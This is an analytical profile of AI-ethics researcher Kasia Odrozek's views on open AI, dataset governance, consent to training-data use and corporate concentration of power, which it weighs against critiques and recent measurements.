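# Kasia Odrozek's public views on openness, accountability and concentration of power in AI

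## Who Kasia Odrozek is and where she has set out her views

Kasia Odrozek (Katarzyna, on more formal documents) is a Berlin-based researcher and adviser on AI ethics. For years she directed the Insights team at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. She has since advised organisations independently and led a business network at UNESCO. Her main subject is openness in AI, meaning who gets to see, use and change the data and models that AI products run on. She argues that a few companies now make the choices that shape AI, mostly out of sight. In her view, other people could see and contest those choices if communities built and governed data and models in the open.

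Much of her work concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce and process language. She has written more about training data, the text, speech and images that models learn from, than about the models themselves. Her first-hand statements on training data are short: a few blog posts, several talks of half an hour or less, and two papers with co-authors. Mozilla has also said a good deal about openness, and its position is easy to mistake for hers.

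### Career

Odrozek's background is in law, political science and product management. The fullest account of her career is her speaker page, *Kasia Odrozek*, on the site of re:publica, the Berlin conference on digital society. She worked with Wikipedia communities on open culture and software, then led product strategy at TapeWrite, her own podcasting platform, where she also developed alternative ways of funding audio publishers. She founded the Berlin chapter of Zebras Unite, a network for a more ethical and inclusive startup and venture capital culture, and for a long time reported on digital and human rights for Global Voices, an international community of bloggers. Her work with Wikipedia had the clearest influence on her later arguments, in which she uses it as her example of a community governing knowledge in public.

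She was at Mozilla by April 2018, the date of the earliest publication under her name in the Mozilla Foundation's online library. She probably left around the end of 2024 or the start of 2025. NGI's profile, *Kasia Odrozek*, dated 10 December 2024, describes her as heading a team at Mozilla. By the first weekend of February 2025, the speaker page (2025) for FOSDEM, a Brussels conference for open-source developers, described her as a former director who "now consults". Profiles can be out of date, however. The Global Solutions Initiative's page, *Katarzyna Odrozek*, gives her title as "Director of Insights, Mozilla Foundation" above a biography that describes the job in the past tense.

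She has also advised the EU AI & Society Fund and the Prototype Fund on grants. By November 2025, she was leading UNESCO's Business Council, according to the OFA Symposium's speaker page (2025). *Kasia Odrozek, UNESCO*, a faculty page from the Barcelona design school Elisava, describes the council as an industry network committed to putting UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI into practice in the private sector. Her job therefore includes working with companies, although she criticises corporate control over AI.

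### The Insights team and Mozilla's position

The Insights team researched and wrote recommendations on what Mozilla calls trustworthy AI, with a focus on transparency, data governance and equity. The Mozilla Foundation's team page, *Mozilla Insights*, lists eight people, including editors, researchers and a project manager, with Odrozek in charge. The team's best-known product was the *Internet Health Report*, a compilation of research and stories about the state of the internet. The foundation's library credits her on the 2018, 2019 and 2022 editions, on a 2019 special about smart-home devices, and on *Shifting power through data governance* (2020), a study of seven alternative ways of governing data.

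The 2022 edition of Mozilla's *Internet Health Report* was the first to focus on a single topic, AI, and came out as a five-episode podcast with 19 speakers from a dozen countries. In it, Mozilla warned that powerful entities were tightening their control over who profits from AI, how it is built and what it is used for.

Odrozek directed the team that produced *AI Transparency in Practice* (2023) and *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), but the library does not list her as an author of either. Ramak Molavi Vasse'i led the first, which covers what people who build AI systems said works and what doesn't. The second examined Common Crawl, a small non-profit whose archive of web pages supplies much of the text in LLM training data. Mozilla found that Common Crawl had improved transparency and competition in generative AI but had also contributed to biased and opaque models.

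Mozilla set out its institutional view in two papers. The first, *Creating Trustworthy AI* (2020), centred on two aims, agency and accountability. Agency meant that people regain control over their experience online. Accountability meant that companies answer for harm their AI systems cause through discrimination, abuse of data or unsafe practices. Mozilla proposed to achieve both by changing how developers build AI, building new products, raising consumer awareness, and strengthening regulation and incentives.

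Openness became central only in the follow-up. In *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, Surman, Bdeir and colleagues (2024) wrote that Mozilla had "come to believe" that open-source approaches and broad market access were key ingredients for agency and accountability. Since 2020, they argued, leading companies had stopped publishing papers and started selling access to their models, while the largest technology firms had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to bolster their own cloud businesses. They wrote that this reduced independent research, gave regulators and the public less to scrutinise, and made it harder for new companies to enter the market. They compared the situation with the late 1990s, when Microsoft came close to monopolising web browsers and Mozilla responded with Firefox.

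In the paper, Surman and colleagues also dispute the claim that powerful models are safer when only a few people control them, arguing that bad actors can abuse closed models too and that openness itself contributes to safety. The first point is true, but it doesn't show whether open or closed release adds more danger. They concede that open source alone will not solve AI's problems. Mozilla is not neutral on this question, since it builds, funds and invests in the kind of AI the paper recommends.

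The web version of the paper, which Mozilla released for public comment on 22 February 2024, credits five writers, and Odrozek is not one of them. The PDF lists her among 18 further contributors, with no description of what each contributed. The paper is therefore useful as context for her work but weak evidence of her own opinions. Her emphasis differs at least from Mozilla's, which puts market competition beside openness throughout the paper, whereas her half of a later talk for the Open Source Initiative is almost entirely about governance, meaning who decides what goes into a dataset and on what terms.

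### Her own statements, in order

The closest we have to Odrozek writing on her own is a set of four posts from late 2024. She wrote them as an "NGI Evangelist" for Next Generation Internet, a European Union programme that funds open internet technology. In *What is inevitable about AI?*, she disputes the idea that AI's present course is the only one available and argues for public interest AI, meaning AI that people build and govern to serve the public before private profit. She puts existing investment in public AI labs at an estimated $850 million and gives three examples of what such AI might already look like: Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech; Common Corpus, a large open text dataset; and Bloom, a language model. She wants public interest AI to be a "complementary counterpoint" to the industry rather than a replacement, and she asks readers whether they find even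 that realistic.

*The Open Web-AI Data Paradox*, which she posted on 19 November 2024 under the username kaodro, argues that AI depends on the open web but that the way companies now collect data from it puts the open web at risk. A third post, *Reimagining Dataset Governance for LLM Training*, is about how people who contribute data could keep a say over it. The last, *When AI Feels Human*, is on a different subject, emotional attachment to chatbots. NGI summarises all four posts on the profile page of 10 December, so the series was complete by then.

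Most of Odrozek's later talks draw on a paper that began in June 2024, when Mozilla and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains and studies open language models, brought together 30 people who build open datasets, which are bodies of training data that others may inspect and reuse. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 13 January 2025. It lists 34 names in three groups, and Odrozek is in the first group, with Stefan Baack, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. Her share in the paper is plainly large, but the text was negotiated, so no single recommendation can safely be attributed to her alone. A post about the paper appeared under her byline on Mozilla's blog (2025) on 21 January.

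She presented the paper at FOSDEM on 2 February 2025, in a twenty-minute talk in the Mozilla track, and again in a lightning talk at re:publica the same year. She also co-wrote a policy brief for Think7, the network of think tanks that advises the G7 governments. In *Enabling an Open-Source AI Ecosystem as a Building Block for Public AI*, published on 3 April 2025, Odrozek, Mishra and colleagues ask the G7 to widen access to open data, pay for the upkeep and governance of open datasets, align national policies on open-source AI, and build up local skills. The first two requests follow directly from the dataset convening. The other two seem closer to the expertise of her co-authors, two of whom work on technology policy at the consultancy MSC, although all of them signed the whole brief.

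Her fullest statement on power in AI came that autumn, in a talk she and Baack gave for the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The talk's web page is undated, but the Open Source Initiative's event schedule (2025) lists it as the day's opening keynote, at noon Eastern time on 3 October 2025. Baack and Odrozek share an abstract for *What should open source AI aspire to be?* and then speak in turn. Baack treats open AI systems as stand-ins for studying closed ones, and Odrozek treats them as places to try out democratic governance. The criticism of Meta for "openwashing" (calling a system open while withholding what others need to study or rebuild it) is in Baack's half. The published transcript is in headings and bullet points, so somebody has probably tidied the wording of both speakers.

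On 18 November 2025 she presented the dataset paper again at the OFA Symposium and joined a panel on open source and AI. According to the abstract of her February FOSDEM talk, *Community Insights*, no large-scale competitive model trained on open-access or public domain data yet existed. The symposium abstract instead described building capable models on openly licensed data as hard work but possible.

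There was new evidence in between. EleutherAI and its partners had released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. In *Building Public Data for LLMs*, the talk that followed Odrozek's on 3 October, Biderman reported results for models trained on one to two trillion tokens, or pieces of words, of this text. The models had 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and matched or beat others with similar training. Biderman also showed Qwen 3, a Chinese model trained on many times more text, as an upper bound. The November claim therefore holds for models of a given size and training budget but does not extend to the strongest systems on the market.

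### What "open" can mean

Much of the disagreement about open AI comes from people using "open" to mean different things. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, the company keeps the model on its own computers. Outsiders can send it requests but cannot inspect it, and they depend on the company for any information about how it was made.

An open-weights model, such as Meta's Llama, is one that anyone can download and run using its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Users can adapt the model and keep using it even if the developer loses interest, but they may know almost nothing about its training data. The licence can also limit the rights of people who download the model. In slides for its *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025), the Open Source Initiative reproduced a clause from the Llama 3.2 licence that withholds rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as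 well as text, from individuals living in the European Union and companies based there.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative issued version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, under which anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer has to provide the weights, the code for training and running the system, and information about the training data. The data requirement is contested. The developer doesn't have to publish the data, but must give enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This means describing all the data used, including any that can't be shared, and explaining where others can get any that is available to download or buy.

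The practical reason for stopping there is that some data, such as medical records, cannot lawfully be shared, and a strict rule would exclude any system trained on it. Critics answer that software counts as open source because others can rebuild it, and that a description of the data is not enough to rebuild an AI system. One objection listed on the Open Source Initiative's own slides is that open data should be required. The critics have the stronger case when someone wants to check whether a model has memorised a particular book, or where a particular bias came from, because that work needs the data itself. In *Open Data and Open Source AI*, the organisation acknowledges that its work on the definition showed data governance to be an unresolved issue. It brought 20 experts together in October 2024 to discuss it.

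A model and its data can differ in openness, so datasets need to be judged separately. Biderman sorts data licences into five classes, from public domain to proprietary, and counts the first three as open: public domain, permissive licences, and licences that let people share and modify a work if they follow conditions on relicensing. Both the collection and each document in it must meet this test. Harvard's Institutional Books fails because the licence on the collection restricts how the books can be used, even though they are all in the public domain. Dolma, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, has an open licence on the collection but fails because three of its four main components are proprietary.

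Even the best-regarded open models can fall short on this measure. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes EleutherAI's Pythia models as fully open, and researchers have used them widely. But they were trained on the Pile, which Biderman, whose group assembled it, now classes as proprietary data. Bloom, one of Odrozek's three examples of public AI, does not meet the Open Source Initiative's condition that people may use a system for any purpose, because its licence forbids a list of harmful uses. Odrozek's own work also treats openness as a matter of degree. According to the abstract for her FOSDEM talk, the dataset paper refers to the Open Source Initiative's definition and goes beyond it by setting out possible tiers of openness for data.

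## Why she thinks open AI can check corporate power

Odrozek traces her argument to a keynote she gave at DokuTech, a technology conference in Kosovo, when generative AI was new to most people. She opened by asking what is inevitable about AI and who should decide. She returned to the question in her October 2024 post, writing that she refuses to accept something merely because someone powerful says so. Mozilla (2025) makes a similar appeal in its annual report, warning that a few companies are competing to control everything from AI hardware to data and telling readers that the choice is theirs.

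Odrozek argues that power over technology is hard to see because most people only use technology. They play with building blocks that someone else supplies, and whoever controls the blocks influences how they learn and, increasingly, how they think and feel. OpenAI, Google and Meta set the direction because they have the money and the talent and are buying up the data and computing that training requires. She doesn't accuse them of bad faith, since companies pursue profit in a capitalist system, but she objects that the same system now covers both pizza delivery and the prediction of protein structures, and that nobody has drawn a firm line between them.

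Her alternative is public interest AI, an idea she credits to several groups, including Mozilla. It would treat the expensive inputs to AI, including GPUs (the chips that train and run models), as shared resources. It would prioritise health, climate and systems that private companies shouldn't build for ethical or security reasons. She doesn't say who would decide which systems those are.

Projects such as Bloom and Common Voice already show that AI could develop differently. Odrozek admits it is much less clear whether such alternatives can grow large enough to matter. She worries about fragmented funding, overworked volunteers and money that comes with conditions. She also writes that being public or open doesn't make a system ethical, so her argument has to rest on a more specific benefit of openness.

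### From datasets to a "governance laboratory"

A year later, she explained what that is in her half of a talk with Baack for the Open Source Initiative. "Every AI dataset is a governance system," she said, meaning that somebody decides what to include, what to filter out and who gets a say, and that these decisions reflect values. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) is among the harshest critiques of open AI, but it contains good examples of what she means. Meta mixed seven datasets in different proportions to train its first Llama model. The makers of Bloom combined 498 and filtered out spam and other noise by hand. These choices affected whose writing each model learned from, and how much of it.

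Closed companies make the same kinds of choices out of sight. Google and OpenAI wouldn't even disclose how many tokens they had used to train PaLM-2 and GPT-4. Odrozek says open datasets make the choices "visible and contestable". Contesting a choice is harder than seeing it. Anyone can inspect a published dataset and object to its contents, but nothing changes unless the maintainers accept the objection or the critic can afford to build another version. Even then, a model trained on the old version stays the same until someone retrains it.

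Odrozek seems to see this problem, because she asks for more than publication. She said that being a mirror for closed systems, as Baack had proposed, "is too small an ambition". She wants open-source communities to serve as a "governance laboratory", where people try out democratic ways of deciding what AI learns and on whose terms. In her account, the dataset convening was one such trial, and the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where data providers set their own conditions, is another.

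### Wikipedia and Sam Altman

Her model of success is Wikipedia. She argues that a community has stronger incentives to uphold ethical standards when its contributors see themselves as part of a public mission. Wikipedia does show that strangers can write and enforce rules for a huge body of knowledge in public. But she also says that in open systems like Wikipedia the rules and data are "shaped fairly". Making them visible doesn't guarantee that, because the people who shape them are volunteers with the time to do it.

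The comparison is also weaker for AI than it looks. Wikipedia's editors control the finished product, so every reader sees the result when they settle a dispute. But people who govern a dataset control only one input to a model, and a company can combine that data with other material, train the model and add its own rules without consulting them.

Her contrasting example is ChatGPT. She cites an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the broadcaster Tucker Carlson had released three weeks before the talk. She quotes Altman as admitting, when pressed on who decides ChatGPT's moral framework, "Ultimately, the person who can overrule these decisions is me." Those aren't his words. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Interview on The Tucker Carlson Show* (2025), he says he is the person to hold accountable, and then, "I'm the one that can overrule one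 of those decisions or our board."

The grammar is loose, but the natural reading is that either Altman or the board can overrule the staff. In *'I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched'*, Fortune's report on the interview, Roytburg (2025) also names both Altman and the board as the final decision-makers. Odrozek therefore puts a paraphrase in quotation marks and leaves out the board. Her point still holds, because a chief executive and a board are also a small group that ChatGPT's users didn't choose.

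The rest of the interview fits her account less well. Altman described a "model spec", a written set of rules for how the model should behave. He said OpenAI had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers, sought outside comment on the rules, and been convinced by users that some restrictions blocked things that mattered. So some of the choices she places "behind corporate walls" are written down and open to comment, although OpenAI keeps the final decision. The example is better evidence that OpenAI controls these choices than that it hides them. OpenAI also adds these rules after a model has learned from its training data, so an open dataset would not have revealed them.

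Altman told Carlson that he used to fear AI would concentrate power in a few hands, but that he now sees billions of people becoming more capable by using the technology. Odrozek's distinction between using a system and deciding how it works is a good reply, because people can gain a great deal from ChatGPT and still have no say in what it refuses to do.

### The objection from computing and tools

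The most serious objection to her argument is that a project can publish everything it has and still depend on the companies it is meant to check. Widder, Whittaker and West made this case in 2023 and developed it in a later version for *Nature*. They accept that openness has benefits, since it lets outsiders inspect, reuse and build on a system, and that a handful of non-commercial projects allow all of this to a high degree. But they argue that projects remain dependent because of the other things an AI system needs.

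One is software. Most developers build models with PyTorch, which came from Meta, or TensorFlow, which came from Google, and both are open source. But when Widder and colleagues wrote, three of PyTorch's four lead contributors worked for Meta and the fourth had previously worked there. A company that leads development of the standard tools can incorporate what outsiders make with them, because that work already fits its own systems. Google also benefits because TensorFlow runs especially well on the chips it rents out through its cloud business.

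Computing is the larger problem, because training a big model is expensive and serving it to millions of people can cost far more. Widder and colleagues cite one rough estimate that running ChatGPT cost more each week than training GPT-4 had cost in total. They cite another that Microsoft would need $4 billion of infrastructure to put ChatGPT into its Bing search engine. Neither estimate comes from the companies, which keep such costs secret. The $850 million that Odrozek counts as invested in public AI labs is about a fifth of the Bing estimate.

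Free data doesn't remove the expense either, because people still have to clean, label and combine it before a model can learn much from it. Widder and colleagues conclude that the fullest openness is necessary but not sufficient for a democratic AI market. They also think openness can backfire, because large companies benefit from the unpaid work of open-source contributors, and some of the same companies have used the language of openness to lobby for exemptions from regulation. They cite Mozilla's announcement of its own AI company as one source for the hope that openness will level the playing field.

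Odrozek doesn't dispute most of this. In the abstract for their talk, she and Baack cite the paper and agree that even "maximally open" systems do not, on their own, challenge the balance of power, partly because training is so costly. They also say that open projects depend on PyTorch and Microsoft's GitHub. She argues that openness has to change who governs AI as well as what developers publish. The more recent *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) supports her on the need for this, arguing that even in open systems the creators and other contributors keep authority over design and release, and so determine which values go in.

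She doesn't explain how better governance in open projects would reduce the power of companies outside them. In the 2024 post she suggests that public AI could "set standards for the industry" if it got ethics and safety right. A non-profit can show that it's possible to share decisions with the people behind its data, but that gives OpenAI no obvious reason to do the same. Wikipedia has governed itself in public for more than two decades, and few commercial platforms have copied it.

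### What openness changes at each layer

Her argument works best for data. An open dataset lets people check its sources, object to its filters and make another version, which they can't do with access to a finished model alone. Yet developers are least willing to share their data. Odrozek says that publishing large training datasets was once common but is now rare because of legal risk and competitive secrecy. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. There are exceptions elsewhere. In the edition's introduction, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

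Mozilla advertises this report on its home page under the headline "Open Source AI Is Winning". In the report, "open" means downloadable weights unless stated otherwise, so even if the headline is right, it is mostly about something narrower than the openness Odrozek argues for. She had left Mozilla by then.

Open weights have become competitive. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a general index, at 60% of the price. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That lag was slightly wider than in October 2025 and about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also depends on the task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October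 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gave the most recent estimates on 3 December, with a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

A delay of a few months lets customers leave a closed company for a model that its developer cannot take back, and the company has to consider that when it sets prices or changes its terms. This is a stronger check on corporate power than Widder and colleagues could have pointed to in 2023.

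This competition isn't the check that Odrozek describes, however. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which made their own decisions about training, just as OpenAI did. Competition has spread control across more companies and a second country without giving the public a part in it. Baack said in his half of the talk that challengers to the American leaders use openness strategically, to level the playing field. If so, they may stop when it no longer helps them, although the weights already released will remain in use.

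Openness does much less to change who controls computing power. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and within three days it stopped accepting new subscriptions. It still planned to release the weights later that month. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that this would let other organisations run the model on their own machines, spreading its use well beyond Moonshot's. Open weights therefore let more organisations run a model, but only if they have enough hardware. That hardware is concentrated in a few firms, and they are buying more. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

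Odrozek's call for shared GPUs addresses this directly, and one of her examples shows that it can work. Bloom's developers trained it on Jean Zay, a supercomputer built for the French government. Widder and colleagues describe this as a rare exception, because even public projects usually rent computing power from large companies. But Odrozek doesn't develop the idea, and computing isn't among the four areas for action in the abstract of her G7 brief. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) goes further and proposes public computing infrastructure and at least one fully open model that comes close to the best proprietary systems. *If open source is to win, it must go public* likewise argues that open-source AI needs public infrastructure and institutions beside it. These proposals supply much of what her argument lacks, but she doesn't estimate what they would cost.

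Distribution, meaning how AI reaches people and who earns money from it, may be the hardest layer for openness to affect. In July 2026 Mozilla reported that open models accounted for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of revenue. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes a paper that puts open models' share of use lower. It found that closed models had about 80% of usage, even though they cost users six times as much on average. If people don't switch for a saving that large, better data governance probably won't persuade them either.

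Mozilla also reports that control is moving to what developers call the harness, the software between a person and a model that controls what the AI can see, remember and do. A company can put an open model inside a closed harness and still set the terms for everyone who uses it. Krikorian says the issue is now "who has the power to shape, audit, and improve" models, more than who can access them. Odrozek had made a similar point the previous autumn, but she did not discuss the harness in her talk or her post.

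### Regulation and antitrust as the alternative

Like Odrozek, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, says that the industry's course isn't inevitable and that the real issue is power. Sarah Myers West, who wrote *Open (For Business)* with two others, was with the institute when that paper appeared. In its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, the institute calls for rejecting the pursuit of ever larger AI models altogether, and one heading reads "It Is Time to Build—Just Not AI." Odrozek instead wants a public counterpart to the industry.

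The AI Now Institute favours pressure from outside the industry. Its *A Roadmap for Action* recommends worker organising, campaigns against data centres, a "zero-trust" approach to regulating AI, and innovation centred on the public rather than on AI. *Artificial Power* cites the court ruling that Google holds an illegal monopoly in search as proof that governments can still act against companies of this size. It also says companies use the phrase "public-interest AI" to justify taking public money, with no clear benefit to anyone else. Odrozek shares some of that worry, since she wants funding without conditions attached, but her G7 brief still recommends that governments support open-source AI, and its abstract says little about restraining the companies that dominate the market.

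The institute isn't against openness. Tiwari's *The Openness Imperative* (2024), which it published, calls openness "not a panacea" but a possible cornerstone of efforts to reverse corporate consolidation. AI Now and Odrozek disagree about what should come first, and on the narrow question of checking corporate power, AI Now has the stronger case. Regulators and courts can order a company to share access, stop favouring its own products or sell part of its business. Those powers apply to computing and distribution, where openness has the least effect. But a monopoly ruling can't determine how a community should choose the data for its own model, the problem Odrozek has spent most of her time on.

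## Why she would limit openness to protect the people who supply data

In a November 2024 post published as kaodro, Odrozek describes a paradox that complicates her case for open data. People who build open datasets take much of their text from the public web, but AI companies have scraped it so freely that many site owners now block them. Blocking AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, can also shut out researchers and people building open datasets. The largest companies can pay for data or exploit legal grey areas, while non-profits and small firms mostly can't.

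Her answer is a data commons, a shared pool of data governed by rules that its contributors or community help set. Those rules might limit who can use the data and for what, which is awkward for someone who wants AI to be more open.

### How much of the web has closed

When Odrozek wrote, the best evidence for the problem was *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024). They examined the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large bodies of training text that all draw on Common Crawl's archive. Their sample of about 14,000 domains combined the roughly 4,000 that supplied the most text with 10,000 chosen at random. They looked for monthly copies of each site's terms of service and robots.txt file from January 2016 to April 2024. Site owners use robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to keep out, but crawlers obey it voluntarily.

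In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three collections came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the sites that supplied the most text, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Terms of service restricted 45% to 55% of all the text, although most crawlers ignore them.

The robots.txt figures probably overstate the loss to open datasets, because a site counts as restricted even if it blocks only one company. Among the largest sites in C4, owners blocked OpenAI from 25.9% of the text and blocked Common Crawl, which open dataset builders rely on, from 13.3%. Losing even 13.3% is serious for researchers, since more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl. Some owners block it only to stop AI companies from downloading its copies of their sites.

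The blocking has continued. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Among news outlets, 55% of those rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI, against 4% of those rated low. If developers respect these requests, their datasets may therefore lose more of the better journalism than of the worse. But the share of web text that passed a test of educational quality rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, so the web is still usable for training.

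The most recent measurement, in Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), covers ordinary sites. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million of them in five European countries' domains in October 2026 and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These results don't contradict the earlier studies, because one weighted sites by how much text they supplied and the other looked only at popular sites. Lawenda's figures are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which left out many sites that block it. In a random sample of Slovak domains, the lists missed about a third of the opt-outs.

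Lawenda also asked who had set the opt-outs. One e-commerce platform, Shoptet, produced 78% of those in the Czech list by turning the setting on for its shops by default. Where owners had to turn on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of a vendor's sites had one. An opt-out may therefore reflect a platform's decision, and a site without one may belong to someone who never thought about it, neither of which is close to what Odrozek means by consent.

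### Consent, shared decisions and shared benefits

In *Reimagining dataset governance for LLM Training* (3 December 2024), Odrozek argued that people should be able to consent to specific uses of their data ("you can use my data for X but not for Y") and withdraw that consent if harm arises or they change their minds. Someone who posted a photograph of their face decades ago didn't expect it to be used to train facial recognition, and even a Creative Commons licence may not have been written with such a use in mind. The usual robots.txt instructions can't solve this, because they block named crawlers without distinguishing between uses.

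Part of what she asked for now exists. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced a line that owners can add to robots.txt to allow search but refuse training, and Shoptet writes this line by default. Lawenda's results suggest that if owners are given more options, platforms will mostly be the ones choosing among them, since few owners change even one setting. Baack and colleagues, in the paper Odrozek co-led, leave open whether it is realistic to expect individuals to set their own preferences or whether groups and platforms should do it for them.

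Withdrawing consent is much harder once a model has learned from the data. During training, an LLM repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the software adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch of predictions. A single document slightly changes a vast number of weights, and later documents change the same ones again. No single part of the finished model holds one person's contribution, so the developer can't find and delete it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without that document, which costs roughly as much as the original training.

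Some methods take less computation than retraining and try to make a model behave as if it had never seen the material, but it's hard to prove that they have removed every trace. Odrozek acknowledges that removing data from a trained model is difficult and says that solutions are emerging. The one tool she names, Spawning, lets people opt out of datasets, which is an easier problem. Open weights make removal from models harder, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Those copies protect users when a company changes its terms, but contributors can't withdraw their data from them.

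Her second proposal is to share decisions about a dataset among the people who contribute to it, build it and pay for it. She cites the governance documents of Common Voice and Bloom as steps in this direction. She admits that somebody must still decide what to include and how to weigh openness against preserving a culture, but she doesn't suggest a procedure for settling disputes over these decisions.

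Third, she thinks contributors should share in the benefits. Countries in what she calls the Global Majority increasingly object when outsiders use their data without a fair return. Her model is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, which created licensing terms to keep the use of Māori language data in line with the community's values and goals.

Odrozek praises both Common Voice and Te Hiku Media, which take different approaches to controlling how data is used. Volunteers record and check speech for Common Voice in more than 120 languages, and Mozilla releases all of it under CC0, a waiver that lets anybody use it for anything. The volunteers can shape what the collection contains, but they can't stop a company from using it in a product they dislike. Te Hiku Media's terms are meant to keep that kind of control. Odrozek doesn't say when a community should prefer one approach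 to the other.

### What the dataset builders recommended

The paper by Baack and colleagues came out of a June 2024 meeting of 30 people from open-source AI startups, non-profit labs and civil society groups. They worked from case studies of EleutherAI's Common Pile and two datasets by the French company Pleias, and agreed on seven principles. Builders should support competition, make datasets reproducible, reduce harm and respect people's preferences, improve diversity, give something back to those who supply data, work with like-minded organisations, and preserve data for the long term.

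Some of these conflict, as the paper acknowledges. If people can withdraw their text at any time, two researchers who download a dataset a year apart will get different versions and can't reproduce each other's results exactly. EleutherAI had no plans to change the Common Pile after publication because it wanted a fixed standard for comparing models, while Pleias hoped a community would keep revising its datasets, the way Wikipedia's community revises its articles.

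The paper sorts datasets into three tiers of openness. In the first, the builders document their sources and methods well enough for someone else to produce a substantially similar dataset. Datasets in the second tier are also free to download, and those in the third also have an open licence that lets anyone use, change and share the contents for any purpose. Dolma and the original Pile are in the second tier, and the Common Pile and Pleias's Common Corpus are in the third.

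Consent plays no part in this ranking. The Pile reaches the second tier although it contains unlicensed work. A community archive that shares recordings only by private agreement doesn't reach even the first tier, because outsiders can't get the recordings they would need to rebuild the dataset. Yet the same paper says "Not every dataset needs to be open access" and mentions projects that restricted access because the people in the data asked for it. Although the tiers are a good guide to what an outsider can do with a dataset, they don't reliably show how its builders treated the people in it.

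The practical advice is more balanced. When collecting data, builders should record the permissions attached to each item, involve local communities in choosing sources, and avoid relying on machine translation to cover more languages. When processing it, they should define "high quality" and check what their filters remove, since a crude list of banned words can throw out medical articles about anatomy. They should let people without technical training check whether a dataset includes their data, and give them a way to have it removed. At release, they should add terms of use only if they can enforce them, and shouldn't restrict works in the public domain.

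The paper also calls for governments to help fund open datasets and to give builders time to correct licensing mistakes before facing legal action, because building these datasets takes so much labour. EleutherAI, for example, had identified about 500,000 books that it believed were in the public domain, but it didn't know how many had usable digital copies.

The paper is evidence of what experienced people thought in mid-2024, but they didn't test whether following their advice produces better datasets or fairer treatment. Nearly all of them probably favoured open data already, given where they worked. The paper recommends involving unions of writers and artists but doesn't report what such unions think of its proposals.

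### Whether openly licensed text is enough

According to the dataset paper, published in January 2025, no model of meaningful size had yet been trained only on open access and public domain text. The abstract for Odrozek's talk at re:publica that year made the weaker claim that building large competitive models with open access data remained difficult, partly because of unreliable metadata and the cost of digitising. In June, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released EleutherAI's dataset and the Comma models trained on it (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025). The dataset draws on 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and code. It excludes all text written by other language models, and works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation, because such licences don't count as open.

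To test the data, they trained identical small models on different datasets, using 28 billion tokens for each. The Common Pile model did better on every test than the models trained on three earlier openly licensed collections. It also beat the model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web collection, on scientific and scholarly knowledge, but lost to it on most other tests. It was particularly weak on everyday common sense, perhaps because few people put an open licence on blogs about hobbies and sport. There was also too little text to train one of the two Comma models on two trillion tokens without repeating some sources up to 16 times, while Qwen 3 had been trained on 36 trillion.

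*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) later compared nine datasets under one training procedure, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The English part of Common Corpus came last. The Common Pile data did better but trailed the best web collections. MixtureVitae, a third dataset with mostly permissive sources, nearly matched FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, on the average of 11 tests. It caught up almost entirely through two tests where training on instructions and reasoning helps. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led 0.64 to 0.59.

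*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) also uses a looser standard for what is permissible, called "permissive-first". It includes a large amount of text generated by other models, and government websites without explicit licences, on the grounds that using those websites is low-risk and probably fair. This may be a sensible legal strategy, but it isn't evidence that strictly open data can compete.

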